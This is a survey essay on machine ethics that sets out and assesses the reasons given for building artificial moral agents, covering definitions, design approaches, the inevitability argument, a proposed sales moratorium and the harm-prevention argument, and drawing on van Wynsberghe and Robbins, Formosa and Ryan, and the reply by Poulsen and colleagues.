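# Reasons for Building Artificial Moral Agents, and How Well Each Holds Up

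## What an artificial moral agent is and what reasons are given for building one

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a person deciding in the moment. Suppose a patient refuses her medicine. A care robot would be an AMA if it weighed the danger to her health against her right to refuse, then either let the matter drop or called a doctor. The field of machine ethics studies how to make machines behave ethically, rather than how people should use them.

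Machine ethicists have offered several reasons for building AMAs. Some say such machines are inevitable, others that they would prevent harm or earn the public's trust, and a few that they would reason about morality better than people do. The most systematic attack on these reasons is van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018). *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* examines them one by one and finds none good enough. Two long replies followed within about two years.

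### What counts as an artificial moral agent

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA) for robots that reason morally about a situation without direct, real-time input from a human user, and whose reasoning aims at more than safety and security. Their argument relies heavily on the second condition. It means that a machine that merely avoids hurting people is not an AMA, however well it does so. Anyone who wants moral machines in order to prevent injuries therefore has to explain why that goal requires an AMA.

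*Making Moral Machines*, by the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan, defines an artificial moral agent (AMA) by adapting three criteria that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed for artificial agents in general. On this definition, an AMA takes in information from its surroundings (interactivity), makes ethical judgements on its own (autonomy), and acts on those judgements in complex and novel situations (adaptability). Autonomy is meant in the computer scientist's sense, which requires only that the machine follow a complex algorithm in response to its inputs without a person controlling it. A self-driving car that can take many routes is autonomous in this sense, but a robot that runs a single pre-programmed route or is steered by remote control is not. Formosa and Ryan also widen the class from robots to "bots", which include software with no body.

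They are less clear about machines that only give advice. They count "advisors" among the bots, and their early examples of potential AMAs include MedEthEx, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics. Yet they do not count a system that warns emergency-call operators of likely heart attacks as an AMA, because it only advises and the operator decides. Excluding advisers fits their definition better, since an AMA acts on its judgement rather than handing it to a person. Some papers confusingly use "AMA" for advisers too, as short for "artificial moral assistant" or "advisor". The distinction matters because a good adviser would deliver some of the benefits people hope for from moral machines.

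A machine can make decisions that matter while hardly reasoning about ethics at all. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video, and offers insulin once the level reaches a set threshold. Inferring blood sugar this way is hard, but the ethical part only requires applying one unambiguous rule that somebody else wrote, which is trivial. A healthcare robot faces a difficult ethical problem, given the information it has, if it must learn from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect her wishes. Cave and colleagues treat the difference between the two cases as one of degree.

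They also distinguish two meanings of "ethical machine". An ethically aligned machine behaves acceptably, by whatever means. A machine with a capacity for ethical reasoning works on ethical problems and may get them wrong. They would rather drop the word "agent", since it raises debates about whether machines have rights and responsibilities.

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that "artificial moral agent" is used in different senses. Some authors mean a machine with rights and responsibilities. Others follow software engineering, where an agent is roughly any program that does things, and rights and responsibilities don't come up. Müller doubts that there is one consistent notion of machine ethics. Weak versions count something as "having an ethics" that nobody would ordinarily describe that way, and strong versions may describe machines that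 do not exist. The worry is fair, and machine ethicists have mostly responded by aiming for a notion between the two, using a classification from the philosopher James Moor.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor begins with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine, for example, is designed to pay out the right sum, but nothing inside it represents honesty. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three built-in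 laws before they act. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adult humans, do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (states of mind that are about something) and free will.

The most important distinction is between implicit agents, such as the cash machine, and explicit agents, such as Asimov's robots. Moor says explicit agents act from ethics, "not merely according to ethics". He recommended them as the proper target for research because he thought implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents were too ambitious for the time being.

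Of the four kinds, Formosa and Ryan count only explicit and full agents as AMAs, because nobody disputes the case for safe and reliable machines. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, include implicit agents as well. On that wider usage, every cash machine is an AMA, and critics who ask for safe robots instead of moral ones are still asking for AMAs. The narrower usage is better because it limits the term to the machines people disagree about. Most of that disagreement concerns explicit agents. Whether a machine could be a full agent depends on theories of moral agency that the people arguing about care robots and cars have mostly agreed to set aside.

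Even so, the border between implicit and explicit is blurry. Formosa and Ryan describe a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane, and swerves into the lane with fewer people because that will maximise total happiness. They call the car an explicit agent, though a crude one, and say someone could probably build it today. The example of the insulin machine suggests a less generous reading. The car solves a hard factual problem (who is standing where) and then applies a single rule that its designers chose for it. Unlike the cash machine, it represents a moral consideration, but it does very little moral reasoning, and it is weak evidence that explicit agents in any richer sense would be easy to build.

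Formosa and Ryan then split explicit agents by scope. A single-domain agent, their "Level 3a", handles the moral problems of one field. Their example is the Ethical Governor, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's software for military robots, which deals with the ethics of war but could not help a family doctor weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care. A general-purpose agent, "Level 3b", could handle almost any situation, including moral problems nobody had prepared it for. It would function like a full ethical agent but without consciousness. A range of cases falls between the two levels. Writing in 2020, they thought simple single-domain agents could be built immediately and general-purpose ones were about as distant as human-level AI.

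### Three ways of building one

A top-down builder writes a moral theory into the machine. The computer scientist James Gips set out early on what this would take. For a robot that judges actions by their consequences, Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, lists four parts: a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting what each action would lead to, and a method of scoring the result. Only the scoring is specifically ethical, and it generally takes the form

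$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ measures how well things go for person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. An egoist robot gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else something positive, and a utilitarian weights all persons equally. A builder who worries about justice can give more weight to the badly off. The arithmetic is easy. What nobody has, Gips pointed out, is a way to predict people's well-being in units that one can add up, or even compare, across persons. Rule-based theories avoid that problem and run into another, since rules conflict and the machine needs some way to decide which of them gives way.

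A bottom-up builder gives the machine many situations with verdicts attached, from experts or from a crowd, and the machine generalises from them as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. Gips compared this to Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up methods. Arkin's design has the laws of war as top-down constraints, which a second module can only make stricter in response to results. The Andersons' programs start with a set of duties and learn from expert judgements which duty should take priority when two conflict. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* appeared in 2009, thought the hybrid approach the most promising.

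Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, came out of a different line of research and look most like hybrids. Developers first train a model to predict text, including a lot of writing about right and wrong, then adjust it using feedback on its answers from people or other models. Both steps are bottom-up. Some developers also train the model on a written set of principles, which adds a top-down element, although the principles shape the model during training and are not stored in it as rules to look up.

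Which of the four kinds such a model belongs to depends partly on its use. A chatbot that answers a question about a dying parent is an adviser. The same model comes much closer to being an AMA if it can send emails and make bookings itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) describes both uses, as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. These models resemble the general-purpose agent that seemed distant in 2020, at least in the range of subjects they cover, since they will discuss the ethics of both war and medicine in one conversation.

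However wide its range, a model is an explicit ethical agent only if the moral considerations it mentions help determine its answers. The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate, according to his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a machine might manage by performance alone. May's stricter definition is more useful here because it makes much the same distinction for language models that Moor made between acting according to ethics and acting from it.

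### How the debate arose

Asimov published his three laws of robotics in 1942, and for decades the question of how a robot ought to behave was explored mostly in fiction. The phrase "machine ethics" dates from 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine*. Four years later Gips gave a talk at a workshop in Florida, which was published in 1994. He dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves" and asked for robots that would behave more like equals, "more like ethical people". His short paper already contains several of the later arguments for building such robots. He wrote that a robot could live as a moral saint, as few humans do, though he immediately wondered whether anyone would like the consequences. He also suggested that a robot might serve as a moral adviser, and that trying to program ethics might teach people how to behave better. He called the whole paper speculative.

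Machine ethics became an organised field in 2005, at a symposium of AAAI, the American society for AI research. The Andersons helped to run it, and the biographical note to their later article, *Robot Be Good*, calls it the first international symposium on machine ethics. The organisers' reasons for the research were that it was "key to alleviating concerns with autonomous systems" and that it might expose problems in existing ethical theories. The published programme (AAAI, 2005) included a comparison of bottom-up and top-down methods and the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism.

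*Moral Machines* followed four years later. Poulsen and colleagues credit Wallach and Allen with coining "artificial moral agent", but Allen and two other co-authors had already used the phrase in a title in 2000. In an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said that the book began from the practical question of how to morally improve the kinds of machines people were already building. He and Wallach did not want to prejudge what morality is or who has it. This approach is reasonable, but it assumes that the machines are coming, and much of the later dispute over inevitability is about how much follows from that assumption.

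Objections came early too. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should remain tools, with human owners who answer for them. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that people will never all agree on which ethical theory to program. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose paper went online in February 2018, didn't dispute those objections but asked whether the reasons in favour were any good. They concluded that they were not, placed the burden of proof on machine ethicists, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

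In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the eight authors answer the critique mostly one at a time because they do not share the same reasons. Adam Poulsen rejects the argument from inevitability but wants AMAs in care work, with strict limits on what they may decide. The roboticist Alan Winfield treats the subject as a scientific question about whether moral behaviour can be modelled in a computer at all, and remains sceptical about using AMAs in the real world. All eight agree that the research is worth doing, but because their reasons differ, a critic could refute any single reason without changing some of these researchers' minds.

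Formosa and Ryan are more systematic. They answer nine objections, defend the positive reasons in turn, and conclude that there is a strong case for developing some AMAs, for some purposes, in some contexts. This conclusion is much weaker, and much easier to defend, than the claim attacked in the critique that any robot able to hurt someone should be a moral agent.

### The reasons

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say there are six reasons for building artificial moral agents, but they discuss seven. Their abstract omits complexity, and their conclusion omits the prevention of harm. Poulsen and colleagues use the list without complexity, while Formosa and Ryan discuss all seven. Consistency is worth treating as an eighth reason. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat it as part of superior moral reasoning, but a machine could be perfectly consistent and wrong every time, so the two claims need separate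 tests. In brief, the arguments are as follows.

- Robots are moving into morally salient contexts, settings such as hospitals and battlefields where what happens matters morally, and so moral machines are inevitable.
- Machines that work among people can hurt them, and a machine that can recognise and resolve a morally charged situation will do less harm.
- Designers cannot foresee everything that a complex machine will meet, so the machine needs moral judgement of its own.
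- People fear autonomous machines, and would trust them more if the machines had ethics built in.
- A machine that can judge what its user asks for can refuse to take part in something immoral.
- Without bias, emotion or fatigue to mislead it, a machine could reason about morality better than people do.
- A machine would decide like cases alike, every time.
- To program morality people must first spell it out, and in doing so they will come to understand it better.

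Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rightly remark that these reasons are intertwined. They think the case sounds convincing at first partly because of this, rather than because any one reason is strong. Wallach's 2009 editorial, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, combines three of the reasons, arguing that robots are coming, that their designers cannot always predict what they will do with new inputs, and that safety therefore requires them to become moral reasoners. Inevitability, complexity and harm look more like three steps of one argument than three separate reasons, and having several premises is not obviously a fault in an argument. If they are steps, testing each one alone will make it look weaker than the whole, since one premise need not establish the conclusion by itself. Still, someone who relies on the combined argument needs every step, and cannot retreat to complexity when a critic challenges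 inevitability.

Cave and colleagues arrived at a different list by asking how ethical reasoning in machines might improve behaviour. It could improve the conduct of the machine or of the people who use it. It could also improve either single decisions or how well the decision-maker fits into morality as a social practice, in which people trust one another, ask for reasons, and apologise when they go wrong. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of motive.

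The arguments from harm and complexity concern the machine's own decisions. The argument from trust mainly concerns how the machine fits into the social practice, because people can challenge a machine that states its ethical reasons, provided those really are its reasons. The argument from superior reasoning is largely about helping humans make decisions. For example, a program could tell a diner that ordering the steak is inconsistent with a commitment to mitigating climate change, extending moral reasoning as a pocket calculator extends arithmetic. The argument from learning about morality concerns how humans fit into that practice, since they might reach clearer theories and perhaps more agreement.

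Two of the eight reasons, inevitability and the prevention of misuse, are not among the four. Cave and colleagues treat inevitability as a condition rather than a motive. They argue that if more autonomous systems are coming anyway, and ethical reasoning would improve their decisions, then there is a moral reason to work on it. This seems the right way to treat inevitability. On misuse, they raise the opposite concern, that malicious designers or hackers could corrupt a machine's moral reasoning and put it to bad use.

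The four-way list also shows that the motives concerning human behaviour do not obviously require an AMA, since a calculator for ethics never has to act. Machines can also behave well without reasoning morally. Factory robots, cash machines and automated metro trains behave acceptably because people did the ethical thinking beforehand and built it into safety measures and limits on what the machines can do. Cave and colleagues therefore ask whether ethical reasoning is a cost-effective way to make machines behave well, compared with the alternatives.

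Assessing each reason on the list involves establishing what its premises are and whether they are true. This is often difficult, because advocates tend to state the conclusion and leave the premises to the reader. If the premises are true, the next question is whether they support building a moral agent, or whether a safer machine, a more restricted setting, or a system that only advises a person making the final decision would do the same job.

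## The claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach wrote in 2011 that AMAs are "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", a line that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote at the start of their attack on the idea. Allen, Wallach and Smit had made a stronger claim in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), where they called the design of AMAs "necessary and inevitable" without qualification and said that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not". A page later, they wrote that they were not futurists and were making no bold predictions about the arrival of AMAs. These statements are hard to reconcile, and much of the dispute depends on what "inevitable" means.

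The argument behind the claim has three steps:

1. Machines that act without a person controlling them will enter morally salient contexts.
2. A machine that acts in a morally salient context needs moral reasoning.
3. So machines with moral reasoning will come.

Nobody disputes the first step. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the second, but they give figures that support the first. Manufacturers sold 41,060 service robots for professional use in 2015, a quarter more than the year before, and 27% of them were for defence.

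The third step also doesn't follow from the second, since people often put machines to work that lack something they need. Allen and colleagues ask what an out-of-control driverless train should do with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They also call the driverless trains of 2006 "ethically oblivious". Those trains were already carrying passengers at airports and had begun to appear on city metros, so if they needed moral reasoning, operators ran them without it. To reach the conclusion, an advocate has to add that builders will supply the moral reasoning, or that the public will refuse the machines until they do.

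### Kettles, therapy dogs and emergency calls

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote a broad view of moral salience from the machine ethics literature, on which any everyday decision can become morally charged because whatever the machine does or fails to do might hurt someone. By that standard, industrial robots need moral reasoning, since they have injured and killed workers. Leaked data can also cause harm, as a person whose details escape from a household device may face blackmail or lose a mortgage. The standard therefore also covers the television, the fridge and the kettle, a result van Wynsberghe and Robbins call "simply untenable".

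In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Ben Byford, a technologist who presents a podcast on machine ethics, answers that moral household appliances are less silly than they sound. Most household devices connect to a hub, and a single AMA there could look after all of them. That would make moral kettles easier to build, but it gives nobody a reason to want one. Formosa and Ryan concede the point about household appliances. They say a toaster should be safe and reliable, and that it is a mistake to infer that no machine should be an AMA because not every machine should be. They are right, but this reduces the second step of the argument to the claim that some machines in morally salient contexts need moral reasoning, and the argument cannot go further until somebody specifies which machines those are.

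Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Trainers make sure that a therapy dog in a home for the elderly is safe and dependable around frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about the ethics of care. Adam Poulsen replies that a dog that understood the residents' values and acted on them would give them a better experience. Perhaps it would, but a reason to want a moral agent does not show that one is inevitable.

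Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this distinction to pose a dilemma about whether people will give the machines in hospitals and armies a moral role. If people will, the argument must show both that machines will inevitably enter these places and that people will inevitably hand moral decisions over to them. The spread of robots is no evidence for the second claim. The critics' example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and detects patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that are associated with a heart attack. It passes its estimate to the operator, who decides what to do and bears the responsibility. Lives depend on Corti, yet it has no moral role, and the critics see no reason to believe that anyone must eventually give it the operator's job. If people don't give machines a moral role, robots will be in hospitals in the way that microwaves and coffee machines already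 are, which should hardly interest a machine ethicist.

The dilemma works against the argument as stated, but it rests on the assumption that people hand over a moral role openly and all at once. Allen and colleagues describe a case in which nobody need have decided to give a computer a moral role. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked it. He phoned and explained himself to a human agent, who lifted the block. A person was involved here, as with Corti, but only after the machine had acted and only because the customer complained. Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation in the same way.

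### If a task takes moral judgement

The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, denies that giving a system a moral role is a separate choice from automating a task. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task also delegates a moral role. Corti is not a counterexample, because it does not do the whole of any such task. It cannot, for example, send an ambulance. If someone automated the entire emergency service, including everything the operators now do, the resulting system would have a moral role whether or not its builders had thought about it.

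Fossa then describes three options for the builders. They could ignore the moral side of the task. They could make the machine stop whenever a moral question came up, but a machine that keeps stopping is not very autonomous, and few people would buy it. Or they could build in some sensitivity to moral considerations, which he prefers, though he accepts that this may prove impossible. A society could also forbid the automation, but he thinks it naive to expect purely moral considerations to settle such decisions.

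This idea repairs half of the argument by explaining how a machine gets a moral role without anyone conferring one. It does not show that a machine with a moral role will reason morally, and Fossa's own list of options includes a machine that does not. Builders can also change the task so that it needs very little moral judgement, as they do when they keep people off the track of an automated metro.

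Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson defend a narrower claim. They write in the same reply that they thought people would inevitably develop autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, which makes the *need* for machine ethics inevitable. They would keep a person in charge wherever the ethics is unsettled, so they don't disagree with Corti. Poulsen argues similarly about care work, where he expects the worldwide shortage of carers to make AMAs necessary. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a forecast that AMAs will be built, because a need can go unmet, as the need for carers has for years.

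Alejandro Rosas, also a philosopher, argues that whether artificial moral agents are inevitable depends on how general machines become. He agrees that the robots of 2019 needed no explicit ethics. Their programmers could work out the right response to each set of facts beforehand and store it as a rule (if the facts are *p*, do *x*), so the robot never had to represent the principle behind the rule. This works in a narrow domain, but Rosas expects it to fail once a machine can learn about facts of every kind and moves freely among people, because nobody can write rules for everything. He adds that general knowledge includes moral knowledge, since a machine that knows about every domain will know about social life, and so about the good and harm that people do one another. Erica Neely, a fourth philosopher in the group, argues that general-purpose machines will move in and out of moral situations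 as people do. She says that denying inevitability means expecting development to hit a "hard stop" somewhere between the toaster and true AI, which she finds implausible. But a legislature could impose a stop even if development has no natural one.

Winfield sides with the critics. In his view implicit ethical agents are inevitable and welcome, but explicit ones are not inevitable.

### Three things "inevitable" could mean

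As a causal forecast, the claim is that AMAs will exist whatever anyone decides, and hardly anybody defends it. Neely comes closest, since she thinks human curiosity will carry the research forward whether or not it is a good idea. Allen and colleagues allow that people may prove unable to develop or manage AMAs, in which case, they write, attention should turn back towards human intervention in what machines decide. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that AMAs are artefacts, so people can choose not to make them, or not to use them once made.

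A second possible meaning is market pressure. As Formosa and Ryan present the argument, commercial demand will push machines into healthcare, childcare and the military, and machines will have to become AMAs to work there. Allen and colleagues add that companies have a further incentive, because a capacity for moral decisions would let them deploy machines in places that would otherwise be too risky. But such pressure varies in strength and can meet resistance. London first tested driverless underground trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs, many passengers did not believe the safety claims, and for decades human drivers remained responsible for taking trains through the stations. By 2006 computers were doing that on the Central Line. The pressure to automate had largely succeeded, but only after forty years, and a human driver was still in the cab.

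Predictions that the pressure would ease have not done well either. In 2021, Sison and Redín thought enthusiasm for driverless cars was fading, since Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes and the projected timeline had stretched to thirty years. By 2025, Reiter, Norman and colleagues had listed Waymo's cars in *Artificial Moral Agents* among the machines already making real-time decisions about the safety of passengers and pedestrians.

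The third meaning is Fossa's conditional necessity, which holds that once people completely automate certain tasks, moral decisions fall to the machine. Formosa and Ryan rely on this for driverless cars, because in an emergency there is no time to consult a person. Sison and Redín call this a "false inevitability" and answer that lawmakers could require humans to be kept in the loop. But a driverless car must be able to brake within a fraction of a second, so such a law would in effect ban it. Their answer shows that people can refuse to automate the task, but not that they can automate it completely without leaving a moral decision to the machine.

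The conditional meaning, perhaps with some market pressure behind it, also best fits what Wallach has done since. He opposes autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, according to *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, a post by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control. Someone who believed that people were bound to delegate moral decisions to machines everywhere would have little reason to campaign against one case of it.

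### What a true forecast would support

Even if AMAs are inevitable, that is not a reason in favour of them. Another influenza pandemic is probably inevitable, which is a reason to prepare vaccines, not to look forward to the pandemic. Formosa and Ryan concede this and recast the argument as a reason not to oppose AMAs, given that they are coming. Sison and Redín reject even this. They observe that the existence of landmines and nuclear arsenals gives no government a duty to deploy them or to invent better ones. There may be a moral case for dismantling them.

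The recast claim is also weaker than it looks, because opposition is futile only if it changes nothing. If artificial moral agents are inevitable only in a weak sense, opposition can still change a lot, including how soon they arrive and which decisions people give them. The London rail workers and passengers didn't stop automation, but they delayed it by a generation.

A forecast does support preparation, and Cave and colleagues use it that way. Researchers can study how to make the machines act well, and regulators can settle in advance who pays when the machines act badly. Byford argues similarly in the joint reply that it is already too late to stop their development, so society has an interest in research that makes them safer and more predictable.

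Advocates sometimes use the inevitability claim to argue that conscientious people should build AMAs before careless people do. This argument works only if the conscientious builder's machine displaces the careless builder's, or at least sets a standard for it. If both machines end up on the market, there are two where there might have been one, and the careless builder has a rival's design to copy.

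### How the forecast has fared

For a long time, the state of the technology gave this claim little support. In the same year as the remark about weak inevitability, Allen (2011) wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". In 2019 Winfield reported that no explicit ethical agents were in use outside laboratories. The few that existed were minimal prototypes that researchers had built to test ideas about how to make such machines. Two years later Sison and Redín noted that AMAs had been described as imminent since the mid-2000s, but none had appeared.

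Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that most people in machine ethics expected moral reasoning in machines would require one of three things: programmers writing a moral theory into the machine, the machine learning values from people's choices, or someone discovering an artificial equivalent of the way humans learn morality. Instead, the ordinary training of large language models, most of which had no specifically moral purpose, was enough to produce models that can pick out the morally relevant facts of a case, turn them into considerations, weigh these against each other and recommend something. How well they do this is a separate question.

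In the discussion beneath Allen's 2011 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to the goal of building machines that follow principles. He argued that people have no set of principles that tells them what is appropriate in each situation, so it is hopeless to try to give one to a machine. He suggested that connectionist machines, which include today's neural networks, might learn from past cases under guidance, as children do. He also wondered whether engineers could then copy the whole skill from one machine to another, as they now do when they install a trained model on a new computer.

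Of the arguments for inevitability, Rosas's holds up best. He said that a machine with knowledge of every domain would also have moral knowledge, and the models acquired theirs in roughly that way, although they learned from text, whereas he had thought a machine might first have to move about the world. The market-pressure reading also gets some support, because companies built these models to sell general-purpose help, and the moral reasoning came with it.

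The original three steps hold up less well. They predicted that machines would enter morally salient contexts, prove to need moral reasoning, and be given it for that reason. The actual order was closer to the reverse, since the capacity arrived first and companies then looked for places to use it. The critics' distinction now also applies in reverse. In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins used Corti to show that a machine could be in a moral situation without a moral role or any moral reasoning. In 2026 a model may have moral reasoning but no moral role, as when one that can discuss the ethics of organ donation is used to translate menus. Since an AMA must act on its judgement, the existence of such models does not by itself mean that AMAs have arrived. Calling their moral reasoning a "by-product" of general training is also slightly too strong, because people later chose which answers to reward,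 and some of those choices were about ethics.

It is harder to say whether people are now handing over the moral role, partly because writers on the subject tend to mix the two things. Reiter and colleagues cite three successes as evidence that AMAs are needed: software that helps nurses judge how urgent a case is, COMPAS, which supports judges' decisions, and Waymo's cars. The nurses' software and COMPAS are like Corti, because a person receives the output and decides. Only the cars act, and it is not clear that they reason about morality when they do. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, points to language models in customer service and to exploratory talk in Estonia of AI judges for small claims. A customer-service system that can refuse a refund without asking anyone has a modest moral role, like the computer that blocked Allen's card.

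Reiter and colleagues also report the objection that talk of inevitability is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever society does. They cite the prohibition of lethal autonomous weapons as evidence that policy can change the path. This is a poor example, because Sison and Redín cite UN reports that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had already found and attacked people autonomously in 2020, during the civil war in Libya. Attempts at prohibition show that delegating decisions to machines is still a choice, but not that everyone will choose the same way.

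Zhu and Lazar now offer a better version of the second step. They write that highly capable systems must be able to recognise and respond to moral reasons to operate safely in "dynamic, open-ended environments". This requirement doesn't apply to the kettle or Corti. It also doesn't imply that anyone will deploy a machine that meets it, because people could keep capable systems out of such environments or keep a person in charge there.

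### The moratorium

If AMAs were inevitable in the causal sense, there would be no point in trying to stop them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think they are not, and propose a moratorium on commercialising robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Academics could still study the subject, while the moratorium would protect users, bystanders and society. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that because the burden of proof is on machine ethicists, other ethicists no longer need to explain why AMAs are a bad idea.

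Winfield responded in Poulsen and colleagues that the moratorium was premature because commercial development had not begun. He did not want a free market either. If AMAs ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, then stricter oversight than ordinary robots receive.

More fundamentally, the two proposals need different support. Showing that the reasons for a product are poor may be enough to shift the burden of proof in an academic debate, but it is not enough to justify a legal ban, because people in a liberal society do not normally have to prove that a product is needed before they make and sell it. John Rawls counted the free choice of occupation among the goods that every citizen needs, and building AMAs is an occupation. Banning sales to protect informed adult buyers from their own choices would also be paternalistic, and paternalism needs its own justification.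 There is therefore a presumption in favour of allowing the sale of AMAs, and anyone who wants a moratorium has to overcome it by pointing to harms.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do mention harms, but most of them don't justify a ban. They worry that the word "moral" will lead people to believe that a robot cares about them. Rules on advertising would deal with the word. If people still grew attached to the machine, that would be a problem with companionable robots in general, and no one proposes banning bad self-help books even though some people stake their happiness on them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that machines will face dilemmas they cannot resolve well, but this is true of machines with no moral reasoning too. For example, a lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car may also trap someone who is fleeing an attacker. A more serious worry is that people will lose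 their own moral skills, but a machine that sets out its reasons leaves people free to examine and dispute them, as the public often does with the opinions of moral philosophers.

The presumption is weakest when the person at risk did not choose the machine. Unlike an adult who buys a talkative companion robot, a patient does not choose the robot that a hospital buys to decide who sees a doctor first. Regulation would not be paternalistic here, because it would protect the patient from someone else's purchase. Regulators do not let companies sell medicines on the presumption that buyers know best, and it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the seller of the hospital robot too. But a *commercial* moratorium would address this concern poorly, because it would stop the sale of the companion robot while governments could go on developing military AMAs largely outside the market.

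Anyone applying the proposal today would first have to decide whether it covers what sellers claim or what their machines can do. Read literally, it covers the claims, so a company could comply by deleting "ethical" from its marketing and selling the same machine. That is part of what the critics want, since they would like people to call safe robots safe robots. A moratorium on the moral capacity itself would cover almost every general-purpose language model on sale, including the ones that draft emails. Zhu and Lazar find a fair grasp of moral considerations even in small models that anyone can download. Developers also couldn't easily remove this capacity, because it came with the models' general training.

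The version that best fits the critics' own argument would restrict moral roles. It would list decisions that no machine may make alone, such as who gets an ambulance, and would apply whether the machine reasoned about ethics or followed a crude rule. Corti would stay legal, as would a chatbot that only gives advice. Brophy also focuses on what a system does once deployed, but would test systems for each role instead of banning them from it. He assumes that language models are not moral agents, and asks whether a system reliably behaves as a decent person would in that job, accepts correction, and can give the people affected an explanation that satisfies them.

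## Preventing harm: whether a safe machine is enough

The argument from harm is that a machine able to recognise and resolve a moral problem will hurt fewer people than one that cannot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the strongest version in the work of the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who wrote that building morally competent robots is "the only way to minimize human harm". They cite the Andersons for the milder premise that machines will clearly be capable of harming people.

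Scheutz's "only" is hard to defend. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out, plenty of machines can hurt people, and we have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where the machines are used. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Machine ethicists were the first to propose moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem.

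The critics also object to calling a safe machine "moral". They quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who called the word a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in human concepts that have no counterpart in how a computer works. One of those concepts is caring about people, so the word may help manufacturers' sales while misleading their customers. Erica Neely replies that the main ethical theories do not require a moral agent to have feelings. She is right about the theories, but the worry is about what customers will think, and few of them will know those theories.

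The Andersons deny that preventing harm was ever the whole aim. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they say that ethics means taking the best available action, even if it hurts someone. For example, a robot looking after a small boy might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a speeding car. This shows that a simple safety rule such as "never knock anyone down" can fail. But the push is still the least harmful thing the robot can do, so the example does not show that ethics goes beyond preventing harm.

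### Three situations in which safety runs out

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe machines and moral machines a false dichotomy. They describe three situations in which a machine designed only for safety would do the wrong thing or have no basis for choosing. They add that a machine needs moral judgement in these situations only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

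One situation is failure to rescue, because a robot that only avoids causing harm will not pull a drowning person out of a river. But engineers can design a machine to rescue people without giving it any ethics. Some public defibrillators, for example, read the heart's rhythm and deliver a shock without waiting for anyone to press a button. Alejandro Rosas makes the same point about Corti, the program that listens to emergency calls. If it became as reliable as a person at recognising heart attacks, it could send the ambulance itself without any moral reasoning, because the rule it followed would be so simple.

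Winfield, who is otherwise sceptical about AMAs, defends calling a robot's rescue of a person "moral". He argues that a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement keeps her safe but also acts morally, because the act expresses care for her. He concedes that robots have no intentions, but says that their designers do and that the robot embodies them. By that test a lawnmower's guard is moral too, since someone fitted it to protect people's feet. Using the word this way is harmless, but it no longer distinguishes machines that reason from those that don't.

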